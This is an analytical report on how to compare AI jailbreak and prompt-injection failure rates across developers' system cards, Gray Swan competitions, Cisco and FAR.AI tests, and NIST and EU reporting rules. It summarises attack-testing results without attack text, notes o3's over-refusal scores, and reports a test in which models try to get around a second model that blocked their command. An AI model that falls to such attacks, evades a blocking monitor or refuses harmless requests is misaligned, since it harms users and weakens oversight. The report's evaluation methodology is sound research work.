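The calculation requires the result for each prompt, because the two overall rates don't show how many failures the models share. It also assumes the prompts are independent. Twenty rewordings of one request provide less information than 20 different requests, so the real margin is wider than the calculated one if a test contains many rewordings. The margin accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for bias in their source.

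### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published their findings on August 27. Both companies compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They used each other's APIs and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude website.

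In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI asked the models 60 questions that its policies prohibit, each in about 20 variations. The main score covers only the 10% of attempts that drew the most harmful responses. On this score, the two Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse than all four.

OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. The grader often marked a response as a failure when the model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing, and this error affected the Claude models more often. In one case, a landlord wanted wording that would hide illegal discrimination. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants.

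Scoring only the worst tenth of attempts probably magnified such grading errors. Suppose two models each give 1,200 responses, of which 24 are harmful, and the grader wrongly flags another 12 from the first model and 36 from the second. The measured failure rates are 3% and 5% over all responses, but 30% and 50% over the worst 120, which include every flagged response. Although the models are equally safe, the grader's extra mistakes on the second model produce a gap of 2 percentage points by the first measure and 20 by the second.

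OpenAI found some grader errors for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too, but also many more genuine jailbreaks, so the errors did not explain these models' poor results.

A second test shows how hard it is to test two companies' models under identical conditions. OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to extract the answer with jailbreak-style prompts. OpenAI's API lets a business give instructions in a "developer message" as well as a system message. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI based the comparison on system messages alone. This made the conditions more alike, but it meant testing OpenAI's models without a protection its customers could use. Whether that was fair depends on whether the reader wants to compare the models or the products a business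 could build with them.

Surprisingly, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off did far better on the tutor test than Opus 4 with reasoning on. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the two best models, but they failed on different kinds of prompt, so a different mix of prompts could have put either one ahead.

Anthropic concentrated on long simulated conversations. Bowman and colleagues used a version of Claude Opus 4 without its usual safety training to invent the scenarios and play the user, and ordinary Opus 4 to score the results. Each misuse score is an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing to help with clearly harmful requests than the researchers expected, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

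Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than the Claude models on Anthropic's tests. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, with high over-refusal scores in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI said that differences in access, and its familiarity with its own models, made a strictly fair comparison difficult. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing tools didn't support that model, and it couldn't run tests that required the models' private reasoning. Even the Claude models ran under different settings, usually with reasoning on in OpenAI's tests and with it off in Anthropic's.

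### Whether differences mean more than scores

Anthropic's researchers considered the absolute scores meaningless but trusted clear differences between models. This is reasonable if whatever distorts the scores affects every model about equally. For example, harsher starting prompts would probably have worsened every model's score but still left the safer models ahead.

The reasoning fails if the prompts favour one side. Anthropic's team knew Claude's problems best, so its scenarios may have exposed more of them. A judge based on Claude might also prefer responses that resemble its own. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from the judge, except in rare cases where a model identified itself, but the judge could still have recognised Claude's style. These two biases would push the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

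Some findings are still hard to explain by bias. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 in Anthropic's tests of misuse, but all three are OpenAI models, so a general bias for or against OpenAI can't explain the gap. The two models also did worse than o3 in OpenAI's own jailbreak test. The comparison of o3 with Claude is less certain. Anthropic had no commercial reason to make o3 look good, but scenarios aimed at Claude's known problems would have made it look better by comparison.

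When two companies each test both models for the same behaviour, they can partly correct for bias. Suppose A's model fails 12% of A's test and B's fails 8%, while on B's test A's model fails 5% and B's fails 7%. Each model looks worse on its own company's test, as one would expect if both companies built their tests from their own models' failures. Let t be the real gap (A's rate minus B's) and h the number of points each test adds to the failure rate of its maker's model:

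t + h = 4

t − h = −2

Assuming the two tests are equally biased, the solution is t = 1 and h = 3, so A's model is slightly less safe. If instead A's test added 5 points and B's added 1, the real gap would be −1 and B's model would be less safe.

The answer is more reliable when the same model does worse on both tests. If A's model also did worse on B's test, even though that test is biased against B's model, the bias can't explain the result. The 2025 exchange doesn't allow this comparison, because the companies mostly tested different behaviours and scored them on different scales.

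### Gray Swan's competitions

An outside tester can compare models on a test that neither company built. Several developers now report results on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which collects its attacks in public competitions. In one held in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). They tried to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from AI agents, without knowing which model they were attacking.

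The UK government's AI Security Institute, the main sponsor, helped to calibrate the automated judge and reviewed every appeal by hand. Its US counterpart was a co-judge. Independent judges can still make grading errors, but those errors are less likely to favour one developer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on had the lowest rate of successful attacks, at 1.47% of chats, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 6.49%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic, at 2.41%. All the models failed many times on every behaviour, and the top five participants each finished with 924 unique successes, which suggests that they had run out of targets. The rates therefore show how much effort a successful attack took more than whether one was possible.

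In a live competition, every model faces different attacks, so its failure rate depends on who attacks it and when. Gray Swan added o3 late, so it took part in about 14,000 chats, while most models took part in 60,000 or more. Seven models remained anonymous at their developers' request, so the public could not tell how those companies' models had done.

In the later prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, participants made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times, according to Gray Swan. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. This criterion gives lower rates than a test that counts every harmful action.

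Fixed benchmarks built from such competitions give each model the same attacks, but those attacks become less effective as models improve. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 63% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark when attackers had 100 attempts, and rivals failed up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By the release of Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, Anthropic was retiring Gray Swan's older benchmark because several generations of Claude models had scored nearly perfectly on it.

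### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results side by side

Both companies now publish results on the replacement, called the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. For each scenario, it estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, then averages those chances across scenarios. The table gives the rates for 15 attempts, as reported in two system cards from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

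| Model | Attack success rate | Version of the benchmark | Safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Early 2026: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | No additional safeguards | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Early 2026: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Whatever the public service included | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Enlarged: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Standard blocking filters | Anthropic, September |
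| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Enlarged: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Standard blocking filters | Anthropic, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Enlarged: 1,810 attacks | – | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Enlarged: 1,810 attacks | On | OpenAI, September |

The benchmark kept its name when it was enlarged, but the version used makes a large difference to the comparison. A reader who took Opus 5's 2.0% from Anthropic's July card and Sol's 27.0% from OpenAI's card would conclude that attacks succeed more than 13 times as often against Sol. When both models are tested on the same version, the ratio is 10 on the early version and less than 6 on the enlarged one. If results on the 28 original scenarios stayed the same and all scenarios count equally, attacks in the nine new scenarios succeeded about 13.5% of the time against Opus 5 and about 49% against Sol. The new scenarios would then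 be much harder for both models.

The September results come from more similar tests. All of the tests allow 15 attempts, and both companies used attacks from the first two quarters of 2026. The difference of six attacks is probably too small to matter much. Most models from other companies also fall between 24% and 53% in Anthropic's chart, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure for Sol.

The safeguards are less closely matched. Anthropic tested its models with its standard filters but without its special protections against prompt injection. OpenAI describes the version of Astra it tested only as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", which may have included protections that Anthropic left off. If so, the comparison favors Astra, which still failed more often than Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

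Anthropic's filters also changed which model the benchmark tested. In 23% of runs, the filters blocked a request to Fable 5.1, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This made little difference to the attack success rate. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

In a separate coding test, Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the valid requests. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Sonnet 5, which never handed a request to Opus 4.8, had a failure rate of 0.3% in the same test. Handing requests to Opus 4.8 was a safeguard against one kind of harm, but it made the product more vulnerable to another. A reader who saw only the failure rates would have wrongly attributed the successful attacks to Fable 5.1.

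Small numbers make the ranking of models with similar rates uncertain. On the common benchmark, attacks succeeded in only five of Fable 5.1's 7,124 runs, and chance alone could easily have halved or doubled that count. In a benchmark of 37 scenarios, one scenario in which the attacker always succeeded would add 2.7 points to a model's rate. The 3.7-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra could therefore depend on a couple of scenarios. The gap between Sol and the two Claude models is much harder to explain this way.

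### Which models the attacks targeted

Gray Swan built the benchmark from the competition's attacks, removing duplicates and keeping those that worked on many of the targeted models. This reduces the bias against any one target but doesn't remove it. Anthropic says that models attacked in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because people tailored the attacks to them. In the early version, these models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic marked their results as not directly comparable. Its September card leaves out all models that had been targets.

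That is a sensible rule for comparing the remaining models, but choosing attacks that work widely will probably exclude those that work on only one company's models, so a model with unusual weaknesses can look safer than it is. This could exclude many attacks, since Zou estimates in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks from Gray Swan's arena also work on other models.

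A live contest can reveal these weaknesses because people adapt their attacks to each target. Anthropic and Gray Swan held one for the launch of Sonnet 5, using 11 new scenarios and hiding the models' names. Each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario against each model, so repeating a good attack couldn't inflate the rate. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

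Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.5 in both the live contest and the fixed benchmark. On the early version of the benchmark, with 15 attempts, the failure rates were 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The selection of widely effective attacks for the benchmark can't be the only reason for Claude's lead, because contest participants could look for weaknesses specific to Claude. The set-up probably didn't help Claude either, because the Claude models ran without additional protections, while the others ran as their developers normally offer them.

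Training on the attacks is harder to rule out. After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks to the laboratories that had co-sponsored it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that they could test their next models. A developer that also trained on the attacks would make its models safer against them, but those models might then do better on later benchmarks with similar attacks than on new kinds of attack. Developers that did not sponsor the competition would lack this advantage.

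### Newer results from Gray Swan

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, and that Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. The highest rate was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also downloadable, had a rate of 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

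Google had earlier reported 0.7% for Argon and zero for Carbon on a Gray Swan benchmark. The tracker may use another version, more attempts or different settings, any of which could explain its higher rates. So even figures for the same model from the same testing firm need checking before being compared. The tracker's own figures for Argon and Carbon are too close to show which is more robust, but the gap between Argon and Nemotron is large enough that it would remain after almost any plausible correction.

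Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but the partnership evidently didn't protect Nvidia, whose model had the worst prompt injection result.

### Two common tests can disagree

Giving every model the same test doesn't settle which test to give. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, both with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the two methods ranked the models differently. These are some of the attack success rates given in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*:

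| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-prompt attacks succeeded about twice as often against Nova Micro as against Grok, but attacks spread over a conversation succeeded almost three times as often against Grok as against Nova Micro. A customer whose users can keep talking to the model should give the conversation result more weight. The two tests also used different prompts, so the length of the exchange may not be the only reason for the reversal.

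GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also swap places, but that could be chance. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if it divided them evenly. If each conversation counts once, the 8.5-point gap between these two models has a margin of error of about 11 points. Comparing their results on each shared scenario might narrow the margin, but this pairing helps less than it would with fixed prompts, because conversations that adapt to the model soon diverge.

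Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. That drop of about 45 percentage points is slightly larger than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Micro. If a common test runs each model in only one setting, the ranking may therefore depend as much on the settings the testers chose as on the models.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran the same search for universal jailbreaks on four models. It defines these as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a category. The categories covered weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts on each model, all based on publicly documented techniques.

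| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The results clearly separate the first two models from the last two. The search found nothing on either Fable 5 or Sol, so the results don't show which is safer. They also don't show that either model lacks universal jailbreaks. The UK institute's experts had found some for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards before its launch, though OpenAI may since have fixed those weaknesses. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, and a developer could meet it by defending against known techniques and still be vulnerable to new ones.

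### Grading against a reference model

Testers can also report how a model compares with a reference model that took the same test, as the industry consortium MLCommons does in its AILuminate benchmark. If the reference model fails 2% of the prompts and another model fails 1%, the second has half the reference's failure rate. This comparison is easier to interpret than 1% alone because the reference model's result gives readers some idea of how hard the prompts were.

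However, the ratio changes as the test gets harder. Suppose the second model's odds of failing are always about half the reference's. On prompts that the reference fails 40% of the time, the second model fails about 25% of the time, or 0.62 times as often. On prompts that the reference fails 90% of the time, it fails about 82%, or 0.91 times as often. Its odds of failing are still about half the reference's, but on the harder prompts it looks almost as unsafe.

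The Gray Swan results show a similar change with real models. With Sol as the reference, Opus 5's attack success rate was 10% of Sol's on the early version of the benchmark and 18% of Sol's on the enlarged one. Opus 5's safeguards also changed between the two tests, so the harder scenarios may not fully explain the increase. A grade based on such a ratio should still be reported with the version of the test, just as a failure rate should.

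If people found the attacks by targeting the reference model, its failure rate will be unusually high and all the other models will look better by comparison. If the reference model's developer keeps updating it, tests run at different times may use different versions. OpenAI notes that the comparison figures for older models in its system cards may come from later versions of those models. A fixed, downloadable model that nobody attacked while building the test avoids both problems, but it also has to be robust enough to remain a useful standard as other models improve.

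## What developers would need to report

Outside testers can run the same test on every model, but companies will keep publishing failure rates from their own private tests. Readers can correct those rates for the number of attempts, the safeguards in place or grading errors only if each company reports how it measured its rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations to anyone who wants to compare attack success rates:

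1. Define what the test measures, including which responses count as failures, which requests matter and what the attacker can do. This would expose differences in policy, settings and number of attempts.
2. Choose estimands that readers can meaningfully compare. This would rule out setting a rate for 392 attempts beside a rate for one.
3. Check that answering each "harmful" prompt really would break the rules. This would remove the harmless questions that inflate some failure rates.
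4. Report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and correct the rates if the errors differ. This would remove false gaps between equally safe models.

A developer can follow most of this advice alone, but producing comparable estimands requires at least two developers to work together. Even if OpenAI documented its challenging prompts perfectly, readers might still be unable to compare its failure rate with Anthropic's. Documentation can show readers that two tests differ, but to estimate how much harder one test is, they also need results on anchor prompts or from a shared reference model.

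Missing details are also hard to recover later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They ran new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. A developer therefore needs to save every response and verdict when it runs the test, even if it publishes only a summary.

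### Government guidance

In the United States, most of the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and all of it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released draft practices for benchmark tests and introduced them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing the result for each test item. Item-level results would let readers compare models prompt by prompt and estimate each prompt's difficulty.

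The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report how much results vary between runs. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. If developers did the same with safety prompts and published the number of failures for each prompt, readers could estimate the failure rate for any number of attempts up to five.

NIST followed in February with a report on statistics, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the estimate depends on which questions happened to be in the test, so a clear difference between two models on a benchmark may not be clear across the wider population. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are reporting and what they have assumed.

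The same report supports measuring difficulty instead of trusting labels. NIST estimated how hard each question in a well-known science test was for 22 models, and found that its estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty ratings.

A third NIST document, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers a draft template for what developers publish about their models. The only compulsory entry for a model is information that identifies it. The more detailed default version recommends evaluation results but leaves performance under attack and margins of error optional. The template covers only the model, not the filters around it, so a developer could complete every entry without mentioning its safeguards.

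However, anyone may extend the template for a particular purpose and make optional entries compulsory for those who adopt the extended version. A version for safety tests could require everything a reader needs to interpret a failure rate. NIST plans to submit the final document to the international standards process, but adoption would still be voluntary.

The strongest advice on comparability comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders whenever evaluators compare models. Evaluators may vary the prompts to find out the best each model can do. But the guidance excludes adversarial testing and refusal tests, so it doesn't apply to most of the failure rates in system cards.

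ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), however, describes draft guidance that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A bank may learn more from its own test, but its results will be harder to compare with those of other organisations.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to document the work. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result should not come from a fault in the test,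 should hold in real conditions and should be the same if somebody repeats the evaluation.

A developer could meet all three conditions with a private test that no other company uses. Requiring external validity would stop the developer from presenting a collection of its models' worst failures as typical use, but would not make its failure rate comparable with a competitor's.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is also binding. As enacted in 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger the public, but must describe and justify what they remove.

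Neither law requires developers to use common prompts, graders or attempt budgets. Both focus on large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons, so they largely don't cover routine failure rates for harassment or hateful content.

### A minimum record for one failure rate

The table combines these proposals into a short record that could accompany any published rate. The last column shows the record for one result in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, an attack success rate of 8.5% on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

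| Entry | What it helps readers judge | What OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Whether the topics and attacks suit the reader's purpose | Given: Gray Swan's competitions from January to April 2026, covering coding, computer use and tool use |
| Selection rule | Whether the test contains unusually hard cases | Missing: OpenAI says only that the attacks are "curated" |
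| Models used for selection | Which models the test disadvantages | Missing |
| Attempts | How persistent an attacker the rate describes | Given: 15 per scenario, with 1 and 10 also in a chart |
| Grader and its criteria | Whether two companies count the same responses as failures | Missing |
| Grader's error rates for each model | Whether a gap comes from grading mistakes | Missing |
| Safeguards | Whether the rate describes the model or the product | Partly given: safeguards on for Astra, but not which ones |
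| Model version and settings | Whether customers get the system that OpenAI tested | Partly given: a "checkpoint", without an identifier |
| Sample size | How much evidence there is | Partly given: 1,810 attacks, but no number of scenarios |
| Margin of error | Whether chance could explain a gap | Missing |
| Anchor prompts or a public reference model | How hard the test is | Partly given: 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no fixed public model |

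Only two of the 11 entries are complete, even though this is one of the better-documented rates in the card. Readers shouldn't need a competitor's document to interpret OpenAI's result, but they can find some of the missing details in one because an outside firm wrote the test and other companies use it. Anthropic's system cards explain that Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on many of the targeted models, and that a nearly identical version of the test had 37 scenarios.

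The margin of error depends heavily on the number of scenarios, because the benchmark averages the chance of success across them. If there were 37 scenarios, and attackers always succeeded in some and never in the rest, the margin for similar scenarios in general would be about 9 percentage points. If 8.5% were instead the share of 1,810 independent attacks that succeeded, the margin would be about 1.3 points. The true margin is probably in between.

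Developers tend to leave out more details about private tests. For the challenging prompts in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that it chose cases its existing models handled poorly, but it doesn't name those models or give the number of prompts. GPT-5.5's failure rate for extremism was 7.5%, compared with 0% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If there were 40 extremism prompts, GPT-5.5 failed three, and chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. If there were 400, it failed 30, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. OpenAI says that most declines in the table are not statistically significant, but it doesn't say whether this one is.

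OpenAI also did better by publishing an estimate for ordinary traffic alongside the GPT-5.5 results on challenging prompts, which should stop readers from mistaking those results for failure rates in everyday use. It also plotted its estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking beside that model's real production data, so readers can see the method's error. Other companies could copy both practices, though neither would show how Claude or Gemini would do on OpenAI's prompts.

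Incomplete records are normal across the field. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks published results against a reporting standard drawn from 52 papers, and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum response length. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Even a shared benchmark can therefore give conflicting results if the testers don't report their settings.

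### Comparing one company's successive cards

Developers also change their own tests, which makes it hard to compare a single company's results over time. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards should "generally not be considered directly comparable" unless they appear in the new table. It explains that policies, graders and datasets all change.

Even a small revision to a test can make comparisons between models misleading. One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model tries to get around a second model that has just blocked its command. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs. On September 22, it added results from a slightly updated version of the test to the same card. On that version, Sol's rate was 7.3% and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's was 4.3%. A reader who compared Luna's new rate with Sol's old one would think the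 two models were nearly equal, although Sol's rate was 70% higher on the same version.

OpenAI handled this revision well by dating the change, explaining it and rerunning the older models. Rerunning models becomes more important when a developer drops a test, as OpenAI did with two prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated. If a developer runs the old and new tests on the same few models before dropping the old one, readers can see roughly how scores on the two tests relate. Statisticians do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

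### Why a developer might prefer an easy test

Suppose two companies have equally safe models, each of which fails 20% of a hard test and 5% of an easy one. If customers compare only the reported failure rates, each company looks better using the easy test, whichever test the other company uses. Both will then report results from easy tests, which are poor at distinguishing good models from each other.

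Reporting a reference model's failure rate on the same test would weaken the incentive to use easy tests. Suppose one company's model fails 20% of a hard test and another's fails 5% of an easy one. If a public model fails 40% of the hard test and 10% of the easy one, both companies can show that their models fail half as often as the public model. This ratio is only a rough guide because it can change with difficulty, but the company that used the hard test would no longer look four times as dangerous.

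The evidence that developers respond to this incentive is indirect. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average. This fits the idea that companies gain little from being easy to check. But outside testers tend to use software that records settings automatically, so the gap doesn't prove that developers were deliberately withholding settings.

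Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the argument. OpenAI publishes difficult tests and unflattering results, with warnings about how to read them. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that outsiders sometimes treat openness as a sign that a company is trustworthy, and report strong industry interest in standard documentation because it would save work.

Difficult tests can even help to sell a new model. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks targets its earlier models, so GPT-6 Astra looks like an enormous improvement over them. Commercial pressure probably discourages only tests that are hard for the model being sold.

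Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% and its developer runs ten equally difficult tests of 500 prompts each. The lowest of the ten results would average about 3.5% by chance alone. Committing to a list of tests in advance would prevent this selective reporting, and the framework by Reuel and colleagues includes this step. Their tool shows readers what is missing but gives no grades, and they describe inconsistent reporting as a coordination problem that one more standard will not solve. Large customers could help by refusing to consider failure rates reported without a complete record.

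### Objections to fuller disclosure

Developers have good reason not to publish their prompts. Once a test is public, a developer can train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the failure rate will fall without the model becoming safer in general. But developers can publish almost everything in the minimum record without the prompts. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers who can't release an evaluation dataset still describe the characteristics that readers need to know.

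A third party can also keep the prompts confidential and run them on every company's models. NIST launched a voluntary programme of this kind in July 2026, with common data and scoring (Defense One, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says that models don't see the test data in advance, which should make the results more rigorous than those of public benchmarks. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet cover jailbreaks or harmful requests.

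Confidential tests also have weaknesses. If the tester uses a company's API, the prompts pass through that company's servers, so the company has to promise not to keep them or train on them. Outsiders also can't check secret prompts for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless prompts in an earlier jailbreak study only because its prompts were public. A tester could allow such checks by regularly retiring a random sample of its prompts and publishing the harmless ones, while independent experts inspect the rest in private.

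Disclosure might also help attackers. A high failure rate in one category shows attackers where to concentrate, and a detailed description of the safeguards could help them find ways around them. The minimum record contains no attack text, which removes the most obvious danger. For the most serious risks, a developer could give the full record to a regulator and delay the public version until it has fixed the weakness. The delay should have a limit so that developers can't use it to hide embarrassing results.

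Privacy is a stronger objection when the prompts come from real conversations, as OpenAI's challenging prompts do. Removing names may not be enough to protect users, and sending the conversations to a competitor or an outside tester would let more people see them. A public reference model avoids this problem because the company can run it on its own machines and publish only the failure rate.

Finally, fuller reporting costs money. The developer already has most of the facts in the record, but measuring the grader's error rates requires people to check responses from each model. If a grader wrongly flags about 2% of safe responses, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 human-checked safe responses per model. A large developer can afford this for its main results, but probably not for every row of a system card hundreds of pages long. The developer could start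 with the rates it uses to claim that one model is safer than another.
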